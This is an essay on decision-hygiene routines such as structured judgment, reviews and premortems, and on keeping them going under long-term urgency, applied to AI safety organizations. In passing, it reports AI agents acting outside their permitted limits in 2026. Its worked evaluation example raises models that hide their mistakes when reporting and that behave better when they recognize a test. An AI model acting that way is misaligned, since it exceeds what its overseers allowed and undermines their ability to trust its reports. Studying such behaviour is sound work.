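# Decision-hygiene practices for preserving deliberation under sustained urgency

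## What decision hygiene is and what sustained urgency does to it

Decision hygiene is the use of routines that reduce errors of judgment without anyone knowing beforehand which errors they will prevent. For example, committee members might write down their estimates before discussing them, or settle the criteria for a job before reading the applications. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein set out the idea in *Noise* (2021), drawing many of their examples from courts, hospitals and insurers, which make the same kind of judgment repeatedly. Decision hygiene is harder to maintain under sustained urgency, a belief lasting months or years that time is short and delay is harmful. People who hold this belief always have a reason to drop any routine whose benefit they cannot see.

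The term "decision hygiene" comes from an analogy with hand-washing. In their summary of *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein note that washing protects people against germs even when they don't know which germs are present. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony called this kind of prevention "a little bit thankless", since no one gets praised for an illness that didn't happen. A remedy for a known problem is easier to defend. A company whose projects always run late, for example, can try to fix the delays and check the next year whether it succeeded. The results of decision hygiene can be seen only across many decisions.

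### Noise and the rules against it

The three aimed their rules mainly at noise, by which they mean unwanted variability in judgments that ought to agree. Bias, by contrast, is the average error. Suppose several people estimate how long it will take to renovate a kitchen. Nearly all of them guess too low, and the average shortfall is the bias; they also disagree with one another, and the scatter is the noise. If one measures error by its average square, the two combine simply:

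mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here noise is the standard deviation of the estimates. If the guesses fall two weeks short on average, with a standard deviation of three weeks, the mean squared error is 4 + 9 = 13. Eliminating the average shortfall would reduce the error to 9, while eliminating the noise would reduce it to 4.

Organizations tend not to know how noisy they are. According to the strategy+business book review *How noisy is your company?* (2021), 828 senior executives gave a median guess of 10 percent for how much expert judgments would vary. In a test at an insurance company, the median difference between underwriters pricing the same policy was 55 percent.

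Splitting a judgment into parts is the rule with the best evidence behind it. Kahneman, Sibony and the strategy scholar Dan Lovallo tell its history in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. In 1956 Kahneman, then serving in the Israeli Army, saw that interviewers' overall impressions of recruits predicted later success poorly. He had the interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability, and a plain average of the scores predicted success better. The interviewers' intuition was also useful, provided they consulted it after the scoring, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

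That last result supports a second rule, which is to delay the overall intuition. People form an impression quickly, on little evidence, and then look for facts that fit it. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony built both rules into a procedure for large decisions, the mediating assessments protocol. A board weighing an acquisition first lists the few attributes that matter, such as hidden liabilities or the quality of the management. The deal team rates each attribute on its own evidence, ignoring the others. Board members then go through the ratings one at a time and hold back general remarks about the deal until all the ratings are on display, unless someone finds a fact that rules out the deal, such as accounting fraud. Then they discuss the deal as a whole and vote.

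Judging independently before discussing keeps a group from losing what its members know. Sibony says that three colleagues asked to write down next year's inflation rate will give very different answers, but if the boss speaks first, the others will move towards hers. If five people make unrelated errors, averaging their estimates divides the noise by √5, which cuts it by more than half. If talking first makes their errors correlate at 0.5, averaging cuts the noise by less than a quarter. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all five share, which matters for a group that hired everyone partly for sharing one view of how much time is left.

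Consulting base rates is the more promising rule against a shared bias. This means treating the case as one of a class and checking how the others turned out. For example, someone renovating her kitchen would find out how long her neighbours' renovations took before considering the details of her own.

How well the rules work outside hiring is largely unknown. In a 2022 interview in Issues in Science and Technology, *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment*, Kahneman called a fair amount of decision hygiene "speculative" and made testing it his top priority for future research. Even in hiring, he said, structured interviews are clearly better than unstructured ones but still not very good predictors. He also saw a real risk of demoralization and bureaucracy.

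The protocol seems to add little time so far. Members of a venture capital firm that adopted it told Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony that the orderly agenda saved time. These are early users' impressions, and the three expected any quantitative effects to take years to assess. Sibony accepts that for some decisions the gain will not justify the effort.

### One emergency and a long hurry

A fire crew does its deliberating in training and drills, then follows the routine when it enters a burning house. It would do worse if it stopped to collect independent written estimates. The psychologist Gary Klein built a school of research on this kind of expertise. According to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, Klein holds that intuition based on experience is a reliable guide in specific contexts.

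Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting the failures of intuition, agreed that firefighters and chess masters can develop intuitive expertise. But in an exchange with the economist Tyler Cowen that appears in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), he said that chief executives meet few problems on which they could have acquired such expertise, "so they better slow down". He wanted them to plan how they would decide, and to do it in stages, without becoming paralysed by analysis.

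Much of the difference lies in feedback. A firefighter sees within minutes whether the water is working. An underwriter, in an example Kahneman gave to Issues in Science and Technology, never learns whether the premium was right, but grows more confident over the years because each new judgment agrees with the old ones. A research group choosing its agenda is closer to the underwriter, though sustained urgency may make its members feel like firefighters.

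An emergency also ends, and afterwards the crew sleeps, cleans its equipment and talks over what happened. When the urgency lasts two years, every review has to take place while other work is due that week. People usually postpone the review, which is reasonable because postponing a single review does little harm.

A hypothetical research group of six makes a plan in January and schedules an afternoon to review it at the end of each quarter. The March review conflicts with a conference deadline and the June one with a grant report. In September a new model comes out and everyone wants to test it. In December people are tired. The group skips all four reviews, each time for a defensible reason.

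Now suppose that at the start of any quarter there is a 15 percent chance that the current plan stops making sense, perhaps because another team has solved the problem, and that a review would always catch this. If the group holds every review, it can expect to spend about eight weeks of the year on a plan that no longer makes sense. Skipping only the March review raises the expected loss to nine and a half weeks. Skipping them all raises it to seventeen, because the group would keep working on an obsolete plan through December. The December review would help only in the following year, so the group gave up an expected nine weeks of work to save three afternoons. Real reviews miss some problems, so the true gain from holding them is smaller, but it could be much smaller and still exceed three afternoons.

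Urgency also affects the meetings that do take place. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony describe how, as urgency and enthusiasm grow before an acquisition, serious problems end up in an appendix and the target's attractive features move to the front. To guard against this, they propose that the board fix its list of questions before the excitement begins.

Some of the best measurements of a hygiene routine under pressure come from hand-washing. *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) analysed over 13.7 million occasions when caregivers should have cleaned their hands, drawn from observations of more than 4,000 caregivers in 35 hospitals. Compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points from the start to the end of a typical 12-hour shift. A summary published under the same title on the patient-safety site PSNet (2015) puts compliance at about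 43 percent in the first hour and 35 percent in the last, a relative drop of roughly a fifth. The drop was larger when the work was more intense, and also larger for people who had worked long hours in the preceding week. Longer breaks between shifts brought compliance back up.

The study is observational and covers shifts and weeks, whereas sustained urgency lasts for years. A strategy review is, if anything, easier to skip than hand cleaning, because it takes an afternoon rather than seconds. The starting level is as striking as the decline, since caregivers already missed more than half the occasions for cleaning their hands in their first hour, before the shift had tired them. Pressure therefore explains only part of the lapse. People get little thanks for prevention, which may well explain some of the rest.

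### High-reliability organizations

Some organizations do keep demanding routines going for decades. High-reliability organizations run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents; the standard examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, began the research on them, and the organizational scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed it into five principles in their book *Managing the Unexpected*:

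- **Preoccupation with failure:** staff report and study near misses, and take a close call as a sign of weakness in the system, since luck may be all that prevented the accident.
- **Reluctance to simplify:** people distrust convenient labels, such as the "tile problem" under which NASA filed the damage that destroyed the space shuttle Columbia.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** those in charge keep watching what is actually happening on the deck or in the control room, including details that no metric captures.
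- **Commitment to resilience:** the organization keeps spare people, skills and money so that it can absorb a surprise and recover.
- **Deference to expertise:** when a problem arises, the decision goes to whoever knows most about it, whatever their rank.

The evidence for these principles is limited because it comes mostly from case studies of organizations that researchers chose for their success. Such studies can't show how many other organizations followed the same principles and had accidents anyway. Building the culture is also slow. Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, reported a falling rate of serious safety events over eight years of changes to its management and culture.

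The principles mostly concern how to run operations, not whether the operations have the right aim. Watching the deck closely helps a carrier crew land aircraft safely, but the crew cannot learn from it whether the ship is in the right sea.

### Why AI safety organizations face the problem

AI safety organizations are nonprofits, funders, research groups and company teams whose stated purpose is to reduce risks from advanced AI. Many of their staff expect transformative AI within a few years, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has given even odds of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI of human ability across the board, by 2030. On that view, less time is left than the eight years Genesis took. The sense of hurry grew in 2026 as companies reported repeated cases of AI agents acting outside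 their permitted limits and OpenAI twice paused part of its training work. If the staff are right about the timing, value is lost the longer a decision waits, and the loss may be large. But a short timeline also leaves fewer chances to correct a mistaken plan, so skipping a review is riskier even though there seems to be no time for one.

An organization in this position can ask three questions about any practice it is considering. Which error does the practice prevent? How much time does it take, including the preparation, the meeting itself and the delay to decisions that wait for it? Will people still do it under pressure in the second year, when a deadline is close and they can't point to the mistake it averted last time?

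## The argument that deciding fast beats deciding carefully

Every review delays a decision or its execution, and the value an organization loses for each week of delay is called the cost of delay. This loss can be large when the organization has rivals. The best-known arguments for deciding fast come from soldiers and from companies in crowded markets, but people in a hurry tend to leave out the exceptions that come with those arguments.

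### Tempo

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who taught air combat and later studied military history, came to see a fight as a race between two decision processes. Each side observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the situation, so both sides have to start again, and the slower side keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. In the briefing slides that Air University Press published as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), Boyd advised going through this loop faster than the adversary or, better, getting inside the adversary's loop.

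*Warfighting*, the US Marine Corps' statement of basic doctrine, adopts much of this. It credits Boyd with the idea that the advantage grows with every cycle, because the slower side reacts later and later until events overtake it. It teaches commanders that any decision is generally better than none, and that waiting for certainty means giving up the initiative. It also teaches them to delegate, because a subordinate who knows the purpose of a mission can save time by acting on what she sees and reporting afterwards instead of asking permission.

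The argument for deciding fast applies even when there is no opponent. Suppose one laboratory tests a new idea every four weeks and picks a good one 60 percent of the time. A more careful laboratory takes eight weeks per idea and picks a good one 80 percent of the time. After a year, the fast laboratory has about eight good ideas and the careful one about five. The fast laboratory has also made more mistakes, but if each mistake wastes only the four weeks spent on it, the comparison already accounts for them.

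Marine doctrine cautions that speed matters relative to the enemy and that no force can keep up a high speed indefinitely, so a pattern develops of "fast, slow, fast again". A group that has been hurrying for two years has had no slow phase. The doctrine also cautions commanders against rushing deliberate planning, where time is often not the limiting factor.

Boyd's loop also has two steps before the decision, observation and orientation. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness*, a blog post on his ideas, describes a contest in which side B has the faster loop but moves in the wrong direction, which helps side A. On this reading, orientation is by far the most important step. A group that stops checking whether its picture of the situation is still right has therefore skipped part of the loop, and gains little from going through the rest faster.

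### Decisions that can be undone

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, made the business version of the argument in his letters to shareholders. *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) quotes his warning against "one-size-fits-all" decision-making. Some decisions are consequential and nearly irreversible, like one-way doors, and Bezos wanted people to make those slowly. Most decisions are easy to reverse, but large companies tend to use the slow process for both kinds.

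A year later, in Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he added a rule of thumb that most decisions should probably be made with about 70 percent of the information one would like to have, and that waiting for 90 percent usually means being slow. The rule depends on the company being good at noticing and correcting bad decisions, a condition he states in the same paragraph. If it is, being wrong may do less harm than people expect.

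Bezos also complained that people in large organizations can stop looking at results and check only that they followed the procedure. He had heard junior leaders defend a bad outcome on those grounds. His complaint is relevant to every decision-hygiene routine, and it is justified when a team holds a review because it is scheduled, even though the review has never changed anything.

He gave no data for the 70 percent figure, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure it. The distinction between doors has lasted better, and Amazon was still explaining it in its 2024 shareholder letter.

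### Eight microcomputer firms

Kathleen Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989) looks at how fast executives decide. In 1984 and 1985, she and her colleagues studied eight American microcomputer firms with 50 to 500 employees. They interviewed every member of each top management team, usually for 90 minutes to two hours, and traced one or two major decisions at each firm, such as whether to develop a new product. To limit the effect of opinion and hindsight, they asked what each person did and when. They counted a decision as starting with the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, and ending when the team committed to act.

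Four firms decided in four months or less and four took at least six months. Eisenhardt gives the averages as 2.8 and 14 months. The names are pseudonyms, and the fast firms come first:

| Firm | Months to decide | Alternatives considered | Weekly operations meetings | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zap | 3 | 4 | 3 | Sales up 50%, went public |
| Forefront | 2 | 3 | 2 | Went public |
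| Promise | 4 | 3 | 2 | Sales up 500%, smaller losses |
| Triumph | 1.5 and 1.5 | 4 and 2 | 3 | Sales up 50%, broke even |
| Omicron | 12 and 6 | 2 and 2 | 2 | New chief executive, sales up 50% |
| Neutron | 12 | 2 | 1 | Bankrupt |
| Alpha | 12 | 2 | 1 | Sales down 1%, returned to profit |
| Presidential | 18 | 2 | 0 | Sales down 30%, continued losses |

The fast teams gathered more information and considered more options, although earlier researchers had mostly assumed that executives save time by doing less of both. They tracked bookings, cash, inventory and engineering milestones daily or weekly, so they already knew the state of the firm when a decision came up. They spent little effort on forecasts, whereas Omicron spent about six months developing a forecast of technical trends.

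The fast teams also compared several alternatives at once, without analysing any of them in great depth. When Zap needed cash, it negotiated with several possible partners while also preparing bank loans, venture capital and a public offering. When its first-choice partner left the talks, the president quickly made a deal with the second. Presidential spent nine months on one product option, and when that collapsed, it needed another five months to find a new one. Eisenhardt suggests that people with several options are less attached to any one of them and so act sooner on bad news about it.

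Disagreement was about as common in fast teams as in slow ones. Fast teams discussed the issue and tried to agree, and if they couldn't, the chief executive decided, often together with the vice president whose area it was. Slow teams tended to wait for agreement or a deadline, and the snap decisions in the study mostly came from slow teams running out of time. The Alpha team, for example, rejected its chief executive's proposal less than a month before the annual meeting. He then chose a different product without consulting anyone, after the decision had taken most of a year.

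Triumph's executives did not travel on Mondays, which they kept for meetings. They started with a four-hour review of sales, engineering schedules and releases. The meetings seem to have helped the team set a new strategy, choose a product and rebudget the whole firm in six weeks.

### Whether speed causes success

Eisenhardt herself calls the evidence linking speed to performance "tenuous". She studied eight firms and used the same cases to form her conclusions and to support them. Her earlier study with L. J. Bourgeois, *Strategic Decision Processes in High Velocity Environments* (1988), covered four microcomputer firms and presented its results as hypotheses. A healthy firm may also find it easier to decide fast, since it has money to spend and fewer disputes over blame.

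Omicron comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Its sales were flat under a chief executive whom colleagues blamed for procrastinating, and rose by half in the first year under a successor who decided faster but also changed other things.

*Strategic Decision Speed and Firm Performance* (2003), by J. Robert Baum and Stefan Wally, used a much larger sample, with data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000. Firms that made decisions faster went on to have higher growth and profit. Because the speed came first, good years making executives decisive can't fully explain the result. But lasting differences between firms, such as better managers, could explain both the faster decisions and the higher earnings. The comparison would also omit any firm that closed before the researchers measured performance.

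Jun's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett's?* reproduces a footnote in which Bezos concedes that his own argument has some survivorship bias, because companies that habitually rush irreversible decisions die before they get large. Anyone who studies only large companies will therefore see the harm done by slowness but miss much of the harm done by haste.

In *The Speed Trap* (2002), a close study of one internet start-up, Leslie Perlow, Gerardo Okhuysen and Nelson Repenning described how the firm's fast decisions helped create a situation that seemed to demand still faster ones. Because they studied a single firm with no comparison, they could show how such a spiral works but not how often it happens. If it is common, a group's fast pace is poor evidence that outside conditions require one, because some of the pressure comes from the group's own earlier choices.

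An experiment would give stronger evidence, but few boards would let a researcher randomly assign how long they can deliberate. The studies support regularly checking current information and comparing options side by side, but not skipping deliberation.

### When a review pays for itself

How long a review may reasonably take depends on how much work lies ahead. Suppose a group has T weeks left and its present plan produces one unit of value a week. It stops all work for c weeks to review the plan. With probability p the review leads to a better plan, which produces 1 + g units a week. Otherwise the group goes back to the old one. After the review it can expect 1 + pg units a week for the remaining T − c weeks, so the review pays if

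(T − c)(1 + pg) > T

which rearranges to

c < T · pg / (1 + pg)

If a review has a 10 percent chance of finding a plan twice as good, then p = 0.1 and g = 1. With a year left, T is 52 weeks, and the review is worth doing if it takes less than about 4.7 weeks. With a quarter left, T is 13 weeks, and the limit is about 1.2 weeks, or six working days. In both cases the limit is one eleventh of the remaining time, so having less time is a reason to shorten the review but not to skip it.

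The limit of 4.7 weeks is not a recommended length, because a group that takes that long only breaks even. If it could learn the same thing in two days, it would gain the equivalent of nearly five weeks' work.

Often most of the group keeps working. If the review occupies a share f of the staff, the limit becomes

c < T · pg / (f + pg)

For one person in a group of six, f is 1/6, and the limits rise to 19.5 weeks for the year and 4.9 for the quarter. A part-time review can therefore run longer, but it also delays the better plan. Suppose a review needs six person-weeks. If all six people stop for one week at the start of the year, the expected gain is 4.1 weeks of the group's output. If one person spends six weeks on it, the gain is 3.6. Stopping everyone for a week does better as long as six people can learn as much in one week as one person can in six.

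For a reversible decision, the relevant period is the time it takes to discover the mistake. Suppose the group would notice the better plan anyway after d weeks of ordinary work and could then switch without loss. The review brings the improvement forward by at most d weeks, so d replaces T in the first formula. If d is four weeks, a full stop is worth less than two days, and Bezos's lighter process is right. A team choosing between two web page layouts will soon know which is better. A research group that has chosen the wrong agenda may not find out for a year, even if it is free to switch, and for that group d is close to T.

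### Where the rule fails

The formula measures every loss in weeks of work, so it leaves out irreversible harm. Suppose a safety group plans to publish a method with a 1 percent chance of helping attackers, a harm the group considers equal to losing ten years of its own work. A review certain to catch the problem would prevent an expected loss of 5.2 weeks. Adding this to the calculation for a year's work doubles the limit, from 4.7 weeks to 9.5.

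It also treats every week as equally valuable, which is wrong when a rival may move first. By the time Neutron's executives chose an alliance, competitors had signed up the big customers and distributors. When there is only one chance to act, a two-week review can lose the whole opportunity. AI companies face this kind of pressure from one another, while a nonprofit studying how to monitor AI systems may lose little if someone else publishes first.

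Usually nobody knows p, the chance that a review will find a better plan. People who chose the current plan are likely to underestimate it, and a group that never reviews its plans has no record to correct them. But the group can work out how large p must be to justify a review. An afternoon is about a tenth of a working week. If the group has three months of work ahead and a better plan could double its output, an afternoon's review is worthwhile when p is above roughly 0.8 percent. Few groups could honestly claim to be more than 99 percent sure that there is no such plan to find.

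Groups under pressure also tend to set T too short. They count only the weeks to the next deadline, although the plan will usually continue after it. A group with quarterly deadlines that does this for two years will have set T to 13 weeks eight times, even though the plan it never examined ran for 104 weeks.

### How much time AI safety organizations should assume

For an AI safety organization, T depends partly on when transformative AI arrives. Many people in the field reason that if time may be short, they should act as though it is, because their work would matter most in that case. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, questions whether it would. The paper defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline turns out to be correct, and compares three dates for the full automation of AI research and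 development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

There are good reasons to expect more leverage if the date is 2027. Fewer people would have had time to work on the risk that AI systems take control from humans, and the risk would probably be higher. But a later date gives the field more time to accumulate money, researchers and understanding. Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Its two estimators multiplied rough probabilities that the world avoids four other failures, including extreme concentration of power. By their estimates, a future without a takeover is 30 to 50 percent more valuable if the date is 2035 than if it is 2027.

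Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore need to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to have more leverage there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could plausibly do this. It doubts that funders could, because a year leaves little time to start projects or train people, which makes large sums hard to spend well.

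Forethought acknowledges that its numbers are weak. One estimator's value for 2027 is almost five times the other's, and both estimators warn that the ranking could have been reversed if they had made their estimates on a different day. But the argument doesn't need more precise numbers, because it only has to show that the shortest timeline doesn't automatically deserve all the weight.

Suppose an organization gives equal probability to having one year and having nine, and expects the same total impact in either case. Pausing for a week loses 1.9 percent of its work if it has one year and 0.2 percent if it has nine, or about 1.1 percent on average. With the same 10 percent chance of doubling its output, stopping all work raises expected output if the stop lasts less than 8.5 weeks, compared with 4.7 if the organization plans only for one year. A research team with a method to test on this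 year's models might reasonably use a limit close to 4.7 weeks. A foundation deciding how to spend its endowment has less reason to, even if the researchers it funds are all in a hurry.

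## The premortem

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed, and everyone writes down why. The exercise usually takes one to three hours, so even a group that plans only as far as its next quarterly deadline has time for it. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies expert intuition, described the method for managers in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), a two-page article in Harvard Business Review. He contrasts it with a medical postmortem, which benefits others but comes too late to help the patient.

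### The procedure

A team holds the exercise when it has a plan but has not yet started work. Klein's version has five steps:

1. The leader briefs everyone on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, each person works alone and writes down every reason for the failure they can think of, especially reasons they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolitic.
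4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until they have recorded every reason.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), whose members run sites for the US Department of Energy, explains some of these rules in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017). Participants may not talk while writing, so that the most vocal don't sway the others. They read out one reason at a time because someone who read a whole list might leave the next person with nothing to add. The writing can last up to 20 minutes, and the facilitator moves on when fewer than a fifth of the participants are still writing. EFCOG also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. Everyone else will help carry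 out the plan, unlike a red team, whose members are assigned to challenge it.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners of air campaigns. A man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting wrote that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another, a senior executive wrote that a research project had failed because the team had no time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned the review in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

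A long list of reasons for failure needs sorting. *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017), a version for national security strategy, has participants judge which of the failures are at all likely before they suggest changes. EFCOG gives each person three sticky notes to put on the risks that worry them most.

### Why assuming failure might help

Klein's explanation starts with prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened and explaining it. Someone who is asked what might go wrong can reasonably answer that probably nothing will. If the leader instead says that the project has failed, that person has to come up with a cause and may then think of others.

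The exercise also makes raising doubts part of the job. McDermott (2023), who works at the research organization MITRE, attended a class in which Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and then asked for comments. She had noticed some oddities in the order of events, but neither she nor anyone else spoke up, and their silence turned out to be part of the lesson. In a premortem, the leader asks people to point out flaws, so keeping quiet looks odd.

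If a premortem works mainly through prospective hindsight, it should help someone planning alone, but if it works mainly by giving people permission to doubt, it should help most in a group with a boss. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott had 43 students do the exercise either individually or in groups and found no significant difference between the two conditions in how confidence in a plan changed. However, the students were judging a university's plan for a password reset, with no boss in the room and little to lose by criticizing it, so the experiment was a weak test of the second explanation.

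### More reasons, and perhaps better ones

People who recommend premortems often quote a 30 percent figure from Klein's article, where he wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". He was citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, points out that people in the study gave about 30 percent more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened. A team that would have listed ten reasons might therefore list thirteen, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

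The mistake also appears in other sources. EFCOG cites the figure as a gain in the ability to identify risks. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health paper, describes it as a 30 percent gain in accuracy.

Later experiments measured how premortems affect confidence in a plan. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. According to *The premortem*, imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as either listing pros and cons or listing only cons. In a later study of 53 students by Keysor and colleagues, confidence also fell more after a premortem than after imagining success or doing an unrelated task.

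Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and neither experiment compared confidence ratings with how a plan turned out. After the students in the 2010 experiment suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Some of that rise may have been justified, but nobody put the solutions into practice.

The best test of the reasons themselves is a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, which *The premortem* also describes. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, randomly assigned them to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find risks in the same project and recommend changes. The project was to add a proximity fuse, which goes off near a target, to a torpedo that had exploded only on contact.

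Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. They counted a risk as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and recommended better changes. They were also better at finding "black swan" risks, which were potentially catastrophic problems that the people running the real project behind the scenario had missed.

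This goes well beyond counting reasons, but the sample is smaller than it looks because the 101 participants worked in teams of four to six. That makes 17 to 25 teams, or roughly ten for each technique. Brainstorming is also easy to outperform. If the premortem teams followed Klein's procedure, they wrote their reasons separately before talking, which alone could account for some of their advantage. A comparison with teams that wrote separately but did not assume failure would show how much.

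EFCOG has more data from real projects but no control group. It reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. Each took about three hours and identified 32 risks on average. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' formal registers, 74 percent came from premortems and the rest from later activity-by-activity reviews. Because the premortems came first, the obvious risks were still there to find, and another method in their place might have done as well. The later reviews found serious and minor risks in about the same proportions as the premortems had, so the premortems had not found all the important ones.

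### Whether the plan changes

A better list is useful only if the team acts on it, and the evidence that teams do is less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or solved anagrams. Some then imagined failing and listed at least two reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome that could be good or bad, or did no such exercise.

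The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led people to blame more of the outcome on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. When participants had a chance to improve their results, such as by doing research or updating a prediction, those who had done a premortem did no more of this than the others.

Luck decides many basketball games, so some of those reasons were probably correct. But people who imagined success in the same tasks attributed less of the result to luck, which suggests that participants were protecting their self-image. The participants also worked alone, on matters that concerned only them. A project team has a manager whose job is to revise the plan, and colleagues who might object if others blamed outside causes such as the weather.

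Teams can still fail to make the hardest change, since it is easier to add a remedy to a plan than to remove a feature that somebody likes. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members in total during a year-long game development project. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One of the main reasons was that the games were too complex (for example, they had too many levels), but few teams simplified them.

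A field test with 48 officer cadets at Michigan Technological University had a more hopeful result. *Premortem light* (2016), a talk about the test, reported that small teams completed six unfamiliar challenges, using a short premortem for half of them and their usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, they made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall. This is rare evidence about what happens when people carry out the plan. But each challenge was short, and the cadets could act on a worry almost at once, whereas a team on a six-month project has time to forget the worries it listed.

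### A worked example

Suppose that four people at a nonprofit plan to spend 26 weeks building an evaluation, a set of tests for AI models. They want to measure how often AI agents admit their own mistakes when they report on finished work. They will spend 16 weeks writing 200 tasks, four weeks running models on them, and six weeks analysing and writing up the results. The leader tells them that it is two months after publication and nobody is using the test. Among their reasons are these four:

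| Why the project failed | Change to the plan | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Models improved while the team was writing, and by the end they all scored close to 100 percent. | Run the newest models on the first 20 tasks in week 4, and write harder tasks if the scores are already high. | 1 week |
| The models recognized the tasks as tests and behaved better than they do in ordinary work. | Base half the tasks on records of real work, and check whether a model can tell them from the originals. | 2 weeks |
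| A company took ten weeks to approve access to its unreleased model. | Apply in week 1, and make sure that public models alone would give a publishable result. | Almost none |
| Safety staff at the companies wanted to know which kinds of mistake agents hide, but the test gave a single overall score. | Show three of these people a page of invented results in week 2, and ask what they would do with it. | Half a week |

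The third reason blames somebody else, and Gandhi and colleagues found that people favour reasons of that kind. The team can't make the company's lawyers work faster, but it can ask them earlier. For any such reason, it helps to ask what the team could have done about it in the first week. The fourth is the most dangerous, since the team could meet every deadline without noticing it. *Two Skillsets You Need to Launch an Impactful AI Safety Project*, a guide for founders, warns that a project can be failing without its founders knowing.

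The changes take three and a half weeks, and the plan has no spare time. If the team adds them without cutting anything, it will finish late or drop them in month four. At 12.5 tasks a week, it can make room for them by cutting the number of tasks from 200 to about 155. This would increase the random error in its results by about 14 percent, which is a small drawback for a test that somebody uses. The game developers mostly avoided this kind of cut. The team could also turn a warning sign into a kill criterion by deciding now what pilot result would make it abandon the project.

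### Premortems by language models

A team in a hurry can get a list of failure reasons from a language model in under a minute, but nobody seems to have shown that such a list improves its plans. In *Adaptive Planning*, Veinott and Lehman (2024) compared students' reasons with GPT-4's for the same plan, but only qualitatively, and they presented the comparison as a first step. Product on Purpose, which publishes a premortem tool for AI agents, acknowledges in *Premortem* (2026) that all the evidence for premortems comes from people.

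In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the factual questions on which their own forecasts would disagree. The forecasts concerned 59 college basketball games and 15 other events, such as whether an airline would file for bankruptcy. The questions the models named matched the real disagreements less well than a random shuffle did, even for the basketball games, where the model had read every scouting report behind the forecasts. Because the test concerns only a model's own disagreements, a model could fail it and still list real risks. But the result is a reason not to treat one generated list as complete. Generating many forecasts separately and comparing them did work, and this resembles Klein's practice of having people write alone before they share their reasons.

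In *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for plans written by language models, the models simulated the consequences of each step of a plan. This cut latent failures, which do not show up immediately, by 69 to 72 percent on leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Asking those two models for a general critique of their own plans reduced total failures by over 40 percent, but for weaker models it helped little or did harm. Neither method is a premortem, because the models never assumed that the whole plan had failed, but going through a plan one step at a time may find problems that a single question about the whole would miss.

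Klein responded to the idea in April 2025 with an essay, "Can AI do pre-mortems for us?" According to the You On AI Field Guide's *The Pre-Mortem Technique*, he thought the models' lists were good but argued that they could not replace what a team gains by doing the exercise together. His 2007 article had described some of those gains: people learn from one another's reasons, feel valued for having noticed something, and are quicker to spot early signs of trouble later. A team can keep these gains and still use the model's list if it brings the list in after everyone has written their own. In the software example, the model would have needed information about the old laptops and a shortcut that the developers had not mentioned to anyone.

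### Keeping it up under pressure

A three-hour premortem takes up about 0.3 percent of a 26-week project. A team could hold twenty and recover the time if just one saved a week and a half of work. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* recommends one to two hours, and advises holding the session early because teams facing a deadline tend to avoid hard truths and press on. Under sustained urgency there is nearly always a deadline, so the start of each new project may be the only good time to hold one.

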